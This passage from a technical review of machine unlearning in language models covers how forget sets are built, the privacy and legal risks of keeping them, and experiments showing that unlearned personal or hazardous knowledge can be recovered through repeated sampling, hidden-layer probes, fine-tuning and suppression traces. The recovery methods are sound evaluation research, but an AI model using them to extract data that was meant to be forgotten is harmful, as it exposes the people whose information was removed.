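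Because the wording matters so little, another model can write the text from scratch. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. They note that having experts assemble a forget set may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while their procedure needs only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity".

GPT-4o-mini first divides the subject into ten parts. For each part, it lists 20 topics at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, which makes 800 topics. It then writes five short textbook chapters on every topic. The forget set consists of the 20,000 longest sentences from the resulting 4,000 chapters.

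These synthetic textbooks often worked nearly as well as WMDP's expert-made forget sets. When Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to the Mistral 7B model, each kind of text reduced its accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 67.5% to 30.9%, although the textbooks did somewhat more damage to its general abilities. With Llama 3 8B, the expert-made text worked much better, reducing accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the textbooks reduced it only to 49.2%.

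For Harry Potter, the textbooks worked better than excerpts from the novels. With RMU on Llama 3 8B again, the textbooks reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the novels from 75.6% to 26.2%, and the excerpts reduced it to 36.8%. The excerpts also reduced the model's score on school mathematics problems from 75.3% to 20.6%, while the textbooks left it at 73.3%. One likely reason is that a novel contains a lot of ordinary English that the model needs for other purposes, whereas a textbook about the novel keeps to its characters and events.

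Variety also seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues removed the steps that divide the subject into parts, levels and topics, the biosecurity text became more repetitive and unlearning became less effective. Asking GPT-4o-mini to list key facts about biosecurity produced a forget set that had no effect when used with RMU on Llama 3 8B.

All of this requires the stronger model's training data to cover the subject. GPT-4o-mini can write about viruses and Harry Potter because the public literature on both is enormous. Its training data presumably didn't include Mara Ilic's hospital letter. If asked about her, it might give a made-up clinic, and the developer would then train the target model to unlearn something the target model had never learned. If GPT-4o-mini did give the right clinic, it would have the same privacy problem as the target model.

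### Asking the target model what it has learned

The target model is the only source certain to contain everything it might disclose. Zhu and colleagues had each target model write its own textbooks, and Mistral's worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, though Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity text. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, use an even simpler procedure in which they give a model the questions from a task it should forget, record its replies, and apply gradient ascent to some of them. They aim to help the model learn a new task, not to protect privacy, but their procedure shows that a developer can obtain forget answers without knowing them. Partial model collapse, which needs only the forget queries, also trains on self-generated responses but does not treat them as text to suppress.

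A single reply does not reliably show what a model has learned. With the invented figures for Mara Ilic, a sampled reply names her clinic only 46% of the time, and the reply may also be a guess. The usual remedy is to ask the same question many times and keep the answers that recur.

Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, a method for matching the forget set to the model's knowledge. They ask the target model five times to recall everything it can about a named person. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, splits the replies into single facts, such as "Mara Ilic, clinic, the Harrow kidney clinic". If a fact mentions something with its own details, such as a book with a publication year, the target model answers a follow-up question about it. GPT-4o then turns every fact into a question-answer pair. Finally, the target model answers each question five more times, and a small classifier discards the pair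 if the new answers contradict the recorded one too strongly.

A false statement can pass this check if the model produces it consistently. Kim and colleagues want to keep such statements in the forget set because the model would otherwise continue to output them to users.

One experiment compared CONFS with two other ways of building a forget set from the names of 20 TOFU authors. The original training data contained 400 question-answer pairs about these authors.

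| Forget set | Pairs | Original facts recovered | Pairs that match an original fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured recall | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS without the final check | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| CONFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

CONFS did best, but it recovered well under half of the facts, and more than half of its pairs matched nothing in the original data. A fact counts as recovered only if a single pair covers the whole original answer, and in more than half of the misses, the forget set contained part of the answer. Even so, Kim and colleagues' experiment on omitted facts implies that whatever CONFS fails to recover will stay in the model.

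The effect on unlearning was mixed. With NPO, the original pairs reduced the average probability of the forget answers from 0.990 to 0.318, while CONFS reduced it to 0.443. But the original pairs also did more damage to answers about other authors, lowering their probability to 0.353, compared with 0.681 for CONFS.

If the developer uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, an outside company receives every fact that the target model recalls. Kim and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which a developer can run in-house to avoid this, only slightly reduced the quality of the forget set.

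### MAGE: from a name to a forget set

Li and colleagues developed MAGE, a five-step method for requests that contain only an anchor. It needs no outside documents and no second language model.

1. The target model writes five to ten short statements about the person, and does so ten times. MAGE picks out the names, dates and other items in each reply, and scores every item *v* by how often it appears: s(v) = (replies that mention v) / 10. Items that score at least 0.2 on RWKU, or 0.3 on TOFU, become nodes in a graph around the person.
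2. The model then describes how each of these items relates to the person, which adds further items. The graph extends up to two links from the person on RWKU and three on TOFU. The weight of the link from item *u* to item *v* is w(u, v) = (mentions of v when asked about u) / (mentions of all items when asked about u).
3. MAGE follows random paths through the graph, starting from the person. The chance of moving from *u* to *v* is proportional to w(u, v) / (1 + earlier visits to v), which favours strong links but still spreads the paths out. It discards paths with an average weight below 0.3.
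4. For each pair of neighbouring items on a path, the target model writes one sentence that connects them to the person, then turns it into a question whose answer is the person's name. In the paper's example, the question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and the answer is Taylor Swift.
5. Paths that start from closely related items and avoid the person produce a neighbour set, such as questions about Ed Sheeran, which can serve as retain data.

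For Mara Ilic, MAGE might generate the question "Which patient attends the Harrow kidney clinic?" with "Mara Ilic" as the answer. The sensitive fact is in the question, but the training loss covers only the answer, so training lowers the probability of her name. A user would ask the reverse question, which clinic Mara Ilic attends.

Li and colleagues compared MAGE with three other forget sets on eight famous people from RWKU, using Llama-2-7b-chat. For the RWKU baseline, GPT-4 wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, and another model and human reviewers checked the questions. For ELUDe, GPT-4o wrote both questions and answers, also from Wikipedia. DirectQA uses the target model to write questions and answers about the person, and keeps those that the model confirms. The table shows the results with NPO. Both scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, so a good method lowers the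 forget score and preserves the neighbour score.

| Forget set | Forget score | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| RWKU | 0.640 | 0.651 |
| ELUDe | 0.369 | 0.453 |
| DirectQA | 0.684 | 0.679 |
| MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 |

MAGE achieved the most forgetting without any outside source, and DirectQA achieved none. But MAGE cut the neighbour score by about 41%, compared with 51% for the forget score. It also lowered the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge quiz questions, from 0.406 to 0.166. ELUDe did similar damage, so the cause is not simply that the model wrote its own forget set. Part of the cause may be that NPO ran without the neighbour set. When Li and colleagues combined gradient ascent with training on that set, the neighbour score stayed at 0.584, but the forget score only fell to 0.486.

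Under NPO, the model's score on direct questions about the famous people fell from 0.672 to 0.198. Training on reversed questions therefore affects the model's answers to the questions users ask, although some of this fall may be the same general damage that shows up on TriviaQA.

MAGE also misses facts. Li and colleagues checked its forget set for one TOFU author against the author's invented profile. The forget set contained his birthplace, a literary prize and several of his books, but not his gender or his parents' jobs. It also included a false birth year alongside the true one, and books that are not in the profile. A fact about Mara Ilic that came up in only one of ten replies would not enter the graph, even if the model would readily give it when asked directly.

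False facts did not seem to matter much. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort MAGE's pairs into correct and incorrect ones, then varied the share of correct pairs from 0% to 100%. Unlearning with gradient ascent hardly changed. This appears to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that never-learned facts cause damage, but the experiments differ. The false statements in MAGE came from the model itself, so it may repeat them to a user. The answers in MAGE were also the names of the famous people, which the model knew well even when the facts in the questions were false.

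Building the graph takes an average of 88 rounds of up to ten queries for each famous person and 14 rounds for each TOFU author. A developer would also have to repeat this process for every model, because different models recall different things about the same person.

With CONFS or MAGE, Mara Ilic would not have to send anyone the name of her clinic. The target model would produce it, and the developer's system would save it to a file and use it in training, as part of the answer in CONFS and as part of the question in MAGE. Secondary leakage could still occur on the developer's side. The file might even reveal more than she would have sent, such as a diagnosis she never mentioned. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CONFS could bring sensitive information to light, and respond that it reveals only what the model has already memorised. That is true of each fact, but the procedure also collects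 those facts in one place under her name, which nobody had done before.

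## Where the answers are exposed outside the model

Suppose Mara Ilic sends the developer a paired forget set, with "the Harrow kidney clinic" as the forget answer. People and machines will handle that file before, during and after training.

| Stage | Who can see the clinic's name | What deleting the copy achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Staff who handle requests, and anyone who intercepts the message | It stops later access but not the use of what someone has already read |
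| Storage | Anyone with access to the server, including an intruder | It ends the exposure if nobody has made a copy |
| Annotation | People who check or rewrite the pairs | It removes the file but not their memory of it |
| Outside model service | The company that runs the model | Little, unless that company also deletes its copy |
| Training | Engineers, and any company that rents out the computers | It removes the file but not the logs or saved models |
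| Back-ups | Administrators, and anyone who restores an old version | Nothing, until someone deletes or overwrites each back-up |

Training leaves copies of the answer that are easy to miss. Engineers often log sample replies to check whether the model still gives the answer, so the logs can contain the clinic's name. They may also keep the original model in case unlearning damages the new one. The original still names the clinic in nearly half of its replies, so anyone who can run it can get the name even after engineers delete the forget set.

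Back-ups make erasure harder in general. The European Data Protection Board brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR. For its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The authorities found that organisations had difficulty deleting personal data from back-ups and did so inconsistently, and that some used ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion. Replacing Mara Ilic's name with a code would not work for a forget set, because the query has to include her name for the model to forget the right fact.

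### The argument for supplying only a name

RWKU supplies only a name because Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid secondary leakage. They argue that a forget corpus may contain private or copyrighted text, and that giving this text to the model again creates another chance for it to leak.

The target model generates texts about the person, which serve as the forget set for existing unlearning methods. As with MAGE, this removes the upload listed in the table above but not the later stages.

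Jin and colleagues support the argument by reasoning about the pipeline and cite no incident or measurement. Li and colleagues, who developed MAGE, add that someone might intercept or mishandle an uploaded forget set, but their only source for the leakage is the RWKU paper. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites better-documented dangers, including the data breach at the credit agency Equifax and hospital staff looking at patients' records out of curiosity. These cases show that stored personal data leaks, but they don't show how often forget sets leak.

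A forget set adds little risk if the hospital letter is still on the web, but if the hospital has taken the letter down, the forget set may hold one of the few remaining copies. A file of many people's requests is also more attractive to a thief than the training data, because it lists names next to facts those people wanted hidden, without billions of ordinary sentences around them.

### Deleting the data or keeping it for unlearning

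A developer that deletes the hospital letter at once can no longer use it for unlearning. A developer that keeps it prolongs the exposure that Mara Ilic wanted to end. Newatia and colleagues describe her risk at time *t* as a sum:

R(t) = R_D(t) + R_M(t)

R_D is the risk from the stored data, such as a break-in, and R_M is the risk from the model, such as a reply that names her clinic. Both accumulate for as long as the data and the model exist. Unlearning is expensive, so companies often collect requests and process them in batches. Newatia and colleagues say the wait can last months. Meanwhile, she bears both risks. Deleting the letter on the first day would end R_D for that copy, but the model would keep naming her clinic until the developer found another way to unlearn it.

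The conflict is greatest when a method needs the original document, because the developer must then keep the letter until training ends. If a question-answer pair is enough, the developer can delete the letter immediately and keep only the pair until then, though the pair still names the clinic.

### What European law says

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can demand erasure on any of six grounds. For example, the data may no longer be necessary for its original purpose, the person may have withdrawn consent, or the organisation may have processed the data unlawfully. The five exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims, and none mentions machine unlearning. Where a ground applies and no exception does, the organisation must erase the data "without undue delay". The EDPB's 2026 report suggests further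 guidance on what this phrase means for back-ups, so the time limit is unclear even for ordinary files.

The GDPR also requires data minimisation: personal data must be adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. The EDPB's opinion on AI models (2024) applies this principle. It accepts that a developer may process personal data, for example to avoid bias, if the developer states this purpose clearly and cannot achieve it effectively with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data. By the same reasoning, the legality of using forget answers would depend partly on how well the alternatives work. If training on the query alone were just as effective, the developer would struggle to show that it needed an answer such as "the Harrow kidney clinic".

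Computer scientists disagree about whether a developer may keep data in order to unlearn it. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Forgetting without Access*, argue that irreversible deletion must come first, citing the GDPR's words "without undue delay" and its principle of storage limitation, which restricts how long an organisation may keep personal data. They warn that unlearning before deletion could create cached or duplicate copies and lead to unlawful processing. Newatia and colleagues state that the GDPR lets developers keep data temporarily for unlearning, because lawmakers cannot demand something technically impossible. They would like stricter deadlines once the technology allows them. Neither view has the authority of a court or regulator.

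One recommendation in the EDPB's opinion favours the permissive reading. It suggests that developers let people report that a model has memorised their personal data and explain how to reproduce the output, so that the developer can assess unlearning techniques. A developer could hardly do this without processing some personal data. However, the recommendation is an optional safeguard for developers who rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires weighing their interests against those of the people in the data. It does not specify how long a developer may keep a report or the original document, or require the person to supply the answer, since a forget query may be enough to reproduce the output.

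The GDPR also applies to work that aims to remove personal data. The EDPB says that developers must document any processing that includes training a model, even if its objective is anonymisation. Based on these texts, using an answer briefly to erase it looks easier to defend than storing it for months while requests accumulate. Brief use would be even easier to defend if no method worked without the answer.

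Unlearning may not end the developer's obligations either. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Training the model to refuse might meet only the condition about queries.

### RELOAD: unlearning after the data has gone

Newatia and colleagues designed a method called RELOAD so that a developer could delete data as soon as a request arrives. They call it partially blind because it uses information saved during training instead of the forget set. At the end of training, the standard version saves the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. This gradient contains one number for each weight, which describes how a small change in that weight would affect the loss.

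The method works because the losses on individual examples add up. If g_D is the saved gradient and g_R is the gradient on the data that remains after deletion, the gradient on the deleted data is

g_F = g_D − g_R

The developer can therefore delete the hospital letter, compute g_R from everything else, and find g_F by subtraction. RELOAD then changes the model in three steps.

1. It takes one step of gradient ascent, adding a multiple of g_D − g_R to the weights. This raises the loss on the deleted data.
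2. It gives each weight *k* a score, (|g_D,k − g_R,k| + ε) / (|g_D,k| + ε), where ε is a small constant. Newatia and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the weight already fits the deleted data closely. RELOAD resets the lowest-scoring weights to new starting values.
3. It trains the model on the remaining data until the loss stops improving.

Only one ascent step is possible, because the saved gradient applies to the model as it was at the end of training. The reset is meant to remove what that step leaves behind.

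This version worked well on image classifiers. In one experiment, a model had to forget a random 10% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. Its accuracy on those images was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's, while the difference with gradient ascent was 18.8 points.

Computing gradients over all the remaining data takes too much computation for large language models, so Newatia and colleagues use a different procedure for them that saves no gradient. The developer supplies a small sample of retain data and questions about the person. The target model answers the questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model run by Anthropic, uses each answer to write a prompt meant to draw out more knowledge. RELOAD then takes one step of gradient ascent on the target model's replies to these prompts, resets selected weights and trains on the retain sample.

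The table compares the results on TOFU with those of NPO plus a retain loss, both with Llama-2-7B-chat. Changes in utility are relative to the original model's score of about 0.63.

| Authors to forget | RELOAD: forget quality | RELOAD: change in utility | NPO: forget quality | NPO: change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | +0.07 | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 0.55 | −0.29 | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| 20 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.08 | −0.13 |

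RELOAD passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality every time, but the model lost almost half of its utility after forgetting ten authors and more than half after forgetting twenty. Newatia and colleagues suspect that the retain sample was too small. It could include at most 195 examples, fewer than the number of forget queries in the two larger tasks. With two authors, the procedure took eight minutes on a single graphics processor and used 7% of the model's weights. Utility rose in that task, probably because of the extra training on retained facts, since even a retrained model scored slightly below the original.

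### Whether RELOAD's information could leak

Standard RELOAD saves a gradient computed from the sensitive data, which might reveal some of that data. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from gradients. Newatia and colleagues argue that this would be difficult here, because an attacker must know how many examples contributed to the gradient or make restrictive assumptions about them, and because reconstructed images are usually unrecognisable. They require only that recovery be difficult in practice.

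This argument is more convincing for the full sum than for what remains after subtraction. If the hospital letter is the only deleted document, g_D − g_R is the gradient of that letter alone. An insider who has the model, the saved gradient and the remaining data can calculate it, and knows it comes from one document. The insider could also test guesses. For a simple question-answer pair, they could compute the gradient for each of twenty possible clinics and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete the saved gradient as well, or recompute it without the letter, after each round of unlearning.

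The language-model version avoids this risk because it needs no written forget answers, but it may still expose the answers. The target model may reply "the Harrow kidney clinic", and the procedure then sends that reply to Anthropic. Newatia and colleagues acknowledge that the questions weaken privacy by revealing what the developer wants the model to forget. Sending the answers would expose a real patient more seriously, although it did no harm in their experiments with fictional authors. A developer could reduce this exposure by running the second model in-house.

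Other methods avoid saving information about each deleted example, but they require more planning or suit different tasks. In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), the developer trains a model with formal privacy protection for the data before any deletion request arrives. After a request, the developer returns to that model and fine-tunes it on the original data that should remain. Song and colleagues generate artificial images that disrupt a classifier's knowledge of a whole class, using only the class label and 5% of the original data. A label such as "bird" specifies what an image classifier should forget far better than a person's name does for a language model.

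### Forget sets for hazardous knowledge

A leaked forget set of dangerous knowledge can harm people who never appear in it. According to Jin and colleagues, the forget corpus for WMDP came from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The individual sources may already be public, but a corpus saves an attacker the work of finding and selecting them. Because the danger depends on the collection as a whole, removing names or other personal details would not reduce it.

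A hazardous corpus is also harder to delete. A developer can delete Mara Ilic's forget answer once the model has stopped giving it, but needs the hazardous corpus again for each new model trained on similar sources. Other researchers also need it to repeat the experiments. Limiting access to approved researchers reduces the number of copies but makes results harder to check, and a single leaked copy can defeat the restriction.

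Publishing a procedure instead of a corpus would avoid distributing the text. Zhu and colleagues' method for writing synthetic textbooks starts from a subject name, so each laboratory could generate its own forget set. A forget set written by the target model contains little that someone with unrestricted access to that model could not already obtain. A stronger model may include hazardous details that the target model never knew, so the laboratory would have to protect the file.

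## What training on the answers leaves in the model

Even if the developer has deleted the forget set, the logs and the original model, training on the answer "the Harrow kidney clinic" may have left something in the unlearned model that remains. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* that putting private answers into the training data risks reinforcing the exposure that unlearning should end. Three different effects could fit that description, and each requires its own comparison.

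| Effect | What happens to "the Harrow kidney clinic" | What to compare the unlearned model with |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened memory | The model gives it more readily than before | The original model |
| Suppression trace | It becomes less probable than clinics Mara Ilic never attended | A retrained model, or the other clinics |
| Knowledge never removed | The model rarely gives it, but it returns under other conditions | A retrained model under the same conditions |

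### Whether the memory grows stronger

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of strengthened memory. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on personal details from the Enron emails and on BBC news articles, then had it unlearn a fifth of the details. They measured how often the model gave the right detail when asked directly, when the prompt also contained a few examples, and after fine-tuning on 50 examples.

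| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Retrained | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| DPO with refusals | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| Refusals only | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |

Gradient ascent and NPO did not strengthen the model's memory by any of these measures. Fine-tuning recovered most of the details, but fewer than it recovered from the original model. The gradient-ascent model was fine-tuned for ten epochs, compared with three for the original.

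Training on refusals alone, which uses none of the answers to be forgotten, left the model disclosing slightly more than before. The difference is too small to prove much because the original model was scored on all the details, not just the fifth chosen for unlearning.

One method that trains on the answers, random mapping, raised disclosure considerably. It shuffles the forget answers among the people and trains the model to answer questions about each person with someone else's details. Correct replies to direct questions rose from 14.5% to 30.7%, or to 40.7% with a retain term. Unlike gradient ascent, random mapping makes the text of the answers more probable. But disclosure rose almost as much for people who were not in the forget set, so repetition of particular answers cannot fully explain the increase. The model may have become more likely to answer such questions with an address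 or a number.

Chen and colleagues also report that one email address became about 40 times more probable after unlearning. It belonged to someone outside the forget set, so the increase was a side effect of the training, not a case of the model learning an answer by being trained to forget it.

The division of the data allows a cleaner test. In each unlearned model, some details had been in the forget set and others had not, but the training was otherwise the same. If training on an answer reinforced it, the included details should be easier to recover. With the Enron data, they were no easier to recover than the omitted ones. After fine-tuning, the gradient-ascent model gave 54.3% of the included details and 54.7% of the omitted ones, and the NPO model gave 56.8% and 58.2%.

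The results are so similar because unlearning one person's details also affected other people's. The probability of an omitted detail tended to fall more when its gradient more closely matched the gradients of the forget set, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. A person's position in the network of who emailed whom made no difference.

A second experiment, on the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's authors, does not clearly show reinforcement. After gradient ascent, fine-tuning brought back 26.2% of the included facts and 8.8% of the omitted ones. But training on refusals, with no answers in the loss, produced almost the same gap, 27.4% against 7.1%. All four figures are also well below the original model's 41.8%.

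A larger forget set also did not make the details easier to recover. When it contained half of the Enron details instead of a fifth, recovery after gradient ascent and fine-tuning fell from 54.3% to 30.8%, while recovery for NPO stayed at about 57%.

### When the right answer becomes the least likely one

Scholten and colleagues tested whether lowering an answer's probability too far reveals the answer. They used ChatGPT to turn 84 TOFU questions with short factual answers into multiple-choice questions with four options each. The correct option was the forget-set answer, reworded so that the test did not depend on the exact text used in training.

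They scored each option by its inverse perplexity, which is the typical probability of one of its tokens, and divided by the total so that the four scores add up to 1. For an answer *a* with probability p and |a| tokens,

score(a) = p^(1/|a|) / (sum of the same quantity over all four options)

Suppose the options for Mara Ilic are the kidney clinics in Harrow, Croydon, Barnet and Sutton, and each name has four tokens. The original model gives Harrow a probability of 0.46 and the others one in a million each. A retrained model gives all four one in a million. An unlearned model that has suppressed Harrow too much gives it one in a billion and still gives the others one in a million each.

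| Clinic | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Croydon | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Barnet | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Sutton | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Her clinic, Harrow, has the highest of the four scores before unlearning and the lowest afterwards. Its score after unlearning is so far below the other three that someone could still identify it as her clinic. In a model that had actually been retrained, the four scores would differ only slightly, by chance, and choosing the lowest would be right about a quarter of the time.

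Scholten and colleagues sorted the questions by the score of their least likely option. After NPO, many of the lowest scores were close to zero, and when the score was very low, the least likely option was usually the correct answer. They found no such pattern after partial model collapse, their own method, which trains the model on its own replies to queries from the forget set.

This is a trace of suppression rather than a stronger memory, since the answer had become less probable, but it could expose the person's information just the same. The evidence is limited to one answer-based method, one small model (Phi-1.5) and a single training run. The observer also needs access to the model's probabilities and a list of options that includes the right one. The kidney clinics within reach of Mara Ilic's home would make a short list, but it would be much harder to guess a set of phone numbers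 that included hers.

Chen and colleagues looked for traces with Min-K, a membership inference test that examines the least probable tokens in a text. The test scored about the same on both models, 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 after, where 0.5 is chance. Because it failed even on the original model, which had seen the data, these scores are weak evidence about whether unlearning left a trace.

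### Forget-set words in unrelated text

Most words in a forget answer are not secret. "The", "kidney" and "clinic" appear in many other sentences, and even "Harrow" appears in articles about the school or the London borough. A model should stop linking Harrow to Mara Ilic but still be able to write the word.

Scholten and colleagues tested this on 100 passages from Wikipedia. Wherever a token from TOFU's forget set occurred in a passage, they compared its probability in the unlearned model with its probability in a model trained only on the retain set. After NPO, the probability was 0.12 lower on average in the unlearned model, and many tokens with a probability near one in the retain-only model had a probability near zero. After partial model collapse, the differences were small and centred on zero.

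The drop shows that NPO's effects spread beyond the forget queries. Someone might be able to use it as a suppression trace and work out a forgotten fact from the words that the model avoids for no obvious reason, but the experiment did not test this. Common words from the forget set would obscure the revealing ones. Scholten and colleagues give no matching figure for words outside the forget set, so part of the drop may also be general damage.

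### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning benchmarks let the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same reply. Deployed chatbots usually sample their replies, and then an improbable answer can turn up if someone asks often enough. If unlearning lowered the probability of "the Harrow kidney clinic" from 0.46 to 0.01, the chance of seeing it at least once in 128 replies would be

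1 − (1 − 0.01)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measure this risk as the expected score of the most revealing of *k* sampled replies. They drew 200 replies to each forget query and calculated this score for every *k* up to 128. On TOFU, a second language model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when it was trained to forget 20 authors, including the average score on facts the model should keep.

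| Model | Leak in 1 reply | Leak in 128 replies | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Retrained | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The retrained model, which never saw these authors, was judged to have answered 62% of the questions correctly within 128 replies. It must have guessed, or the judge must have accepted some replies too readily. The NPO model reached 75%, and only the 13 points above the retrained model suggest that NPO left knowledge in the model. For gradient difference, the excess over the retrained model is nearly as large as for the original model.

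The last row in the table is RULE, a method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose (it is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method for unlearning with the same name). In each round, they sample replies from the current model, add the ones that reveal a forget answer to the forget set, and train against them too. The model trains on more versions of the sensitive text than under ordinary gradient difference, yet it leaks far less. If repeated training on answers reinforced them, it should leak more. RULE also adds sampled replies to the retain set, which may explain why the model kept more of its other knowledge.

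RULE and partial model collapse both ended up far below the retrained model. This is good for confidentiality, but it does not match the result of retraining.

Sampling settings also affect how much leaks. When the model could choose only from the most probable tokens, those making up the top 20% of the probability, extra replies revealed almost nothing new. In one example, the worst of the NPO model's 128 replies named the wrong author under this restriction, but the right one when the model could choose from all tokens.

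The Llama-2-7B model unlearned with NPO was tested on BBC news articles from MUSE, using word overlap with short answers as the score. It scored 0.23 for one reply and 0.94 for 128 replies, almost the same as the original model's 0.97.

After unlearning with NPO, the Zephyr-7B model produced gibberish on WMDP's biology questions, so sampling revealed nothing. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. Anyone can see that a model is avoiding an entire subject, but this trace of suppression reveals the subject and not the details.

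### What the hidden layers still hold

An answer can disappear from a model's output while the layers before it still represent the answer. The last layer turns the activations into one score per token and converts these scores into probabilities. If a change in the activations adds the same constant *c* to every score V, the probabilities stay the same:

e^(Vᵢ + c) / Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ + c) = e^(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ)

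The activations could therefore differ between patients of the Harrow and Croydon clinics even if the model's output does not. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version. The information that reaches the output is limited by how unevenly the last layer responds to such a change, but the information in the activations is not. The proof shows that this gap between activations and output can exist, but leaves open whether unlearning creates it.

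The researchers trained probes on unlearned models. A probe is a small decoder that uses the activations of one layer to generate an answer the model was meant to forget. They trained each probe on 80% of the question-and-answer pairs in the forget set and tested it on the other 20%, so it could not just repeat answers from its training. The experiments covered TOFU, BBC news and WMDP, with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

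For nearly every method, the probes recovered more from some hidden layers than appeared in the model's output. For example, one forget query was about when the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. The NPO model output 2004 and the SimNPO model output 2000, but probes on layer 28 of both models produced the correct year, 2005.

These results suggest that unlearning never removed some of the knowledge. They would be more convincing with the same probes on a model retrained without the data, because a probe trained on 80% of the pairs can learn what kind of answer to expect and guess well. The repeated-sampling experiment shows how much such a retrained model can get right. The probes also recovered verbatim news text, which is less likely to be the result of guessing.

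Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern without probes by comparing each layer's activations before and after unlearning, on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. With NPO, similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28, so most of the model processed the private details much as before. With RMU, it fell to 0.83 at layer 20. The larger change fits RMU's low recovery rate after fine-tuning, but the model's score on ordinary news questions also dropped from 27.4 to 8.4, so it may have been too damaged to answer most questions on any topic. On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that probes recovered more information after RMU than expected from the model's low multiple-choice accuracy.

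Their remedy, PARS, adds probes to the training for reading the forget answers from several layers. The model learns to make these probes fail while NPO lowers the answers' probability in the output. On TOFU, the model's score on a membership inference test fell from −1.8 to −104.6, while the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. The paper counts a lower score as better forgetting. By the reasoning behind MUSE, however, a score so far from the others could itself show that the model once learned the text. Settling this would require a retrained model's score, which the comparison does not include.

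### Recovery through further training

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and measure how much of the rest returns. The result matters because companies routinely fine-tune models on new text, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can do the same.

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran 75 such training steps on models that had unlearned BBC articles. The table shows how much the models' continuations overlap with the real articles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

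| Method | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Gradient difference and SimNPO ended up above the original model's score of 56.3, but the original model did not receive the 75 steps of further training, which would probably have raised its score too. So although this result looks like the best evidence in these studies that answer-based training strengthens memory, without that control it shows at most that a lot of knowledge was left to recover. Confirming even that would require a retrained model, to measure how much the fine-tuning text taught from scratch.

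The Enron experiment includes both controls. The same kind of fine-tuning brought the original model to 60.6%, the NPO model to 56.8% and the retrained model to 13.1%. Most of the gap between the NPO and retrained models must come from knowledge that NPO never removed. The retrained model's 13.1% probably comes from guessing, since many work email addresses can be worked out from a person's name.

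Chen and colleagues reduced this residue by changing more of the layers. Their method trains the model so that its activations from layer 20 onwards return to what they were before it learned the private data. Recovery after fine-tuning fell to 34.1%, and the score on ordinary news questions stayed at 27.7.

### Exposure after exact retraining

Even perfect unlearning can reveal deleted data to someone who kept a copy of the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a full dataset, then trained new ones from the same starting point without a tenth of the data. They did not train on the deleted text to unlearn it. They then tried to reconstruct that text by comparing the old and new models' predictions, since the differences point to what the developer removed.

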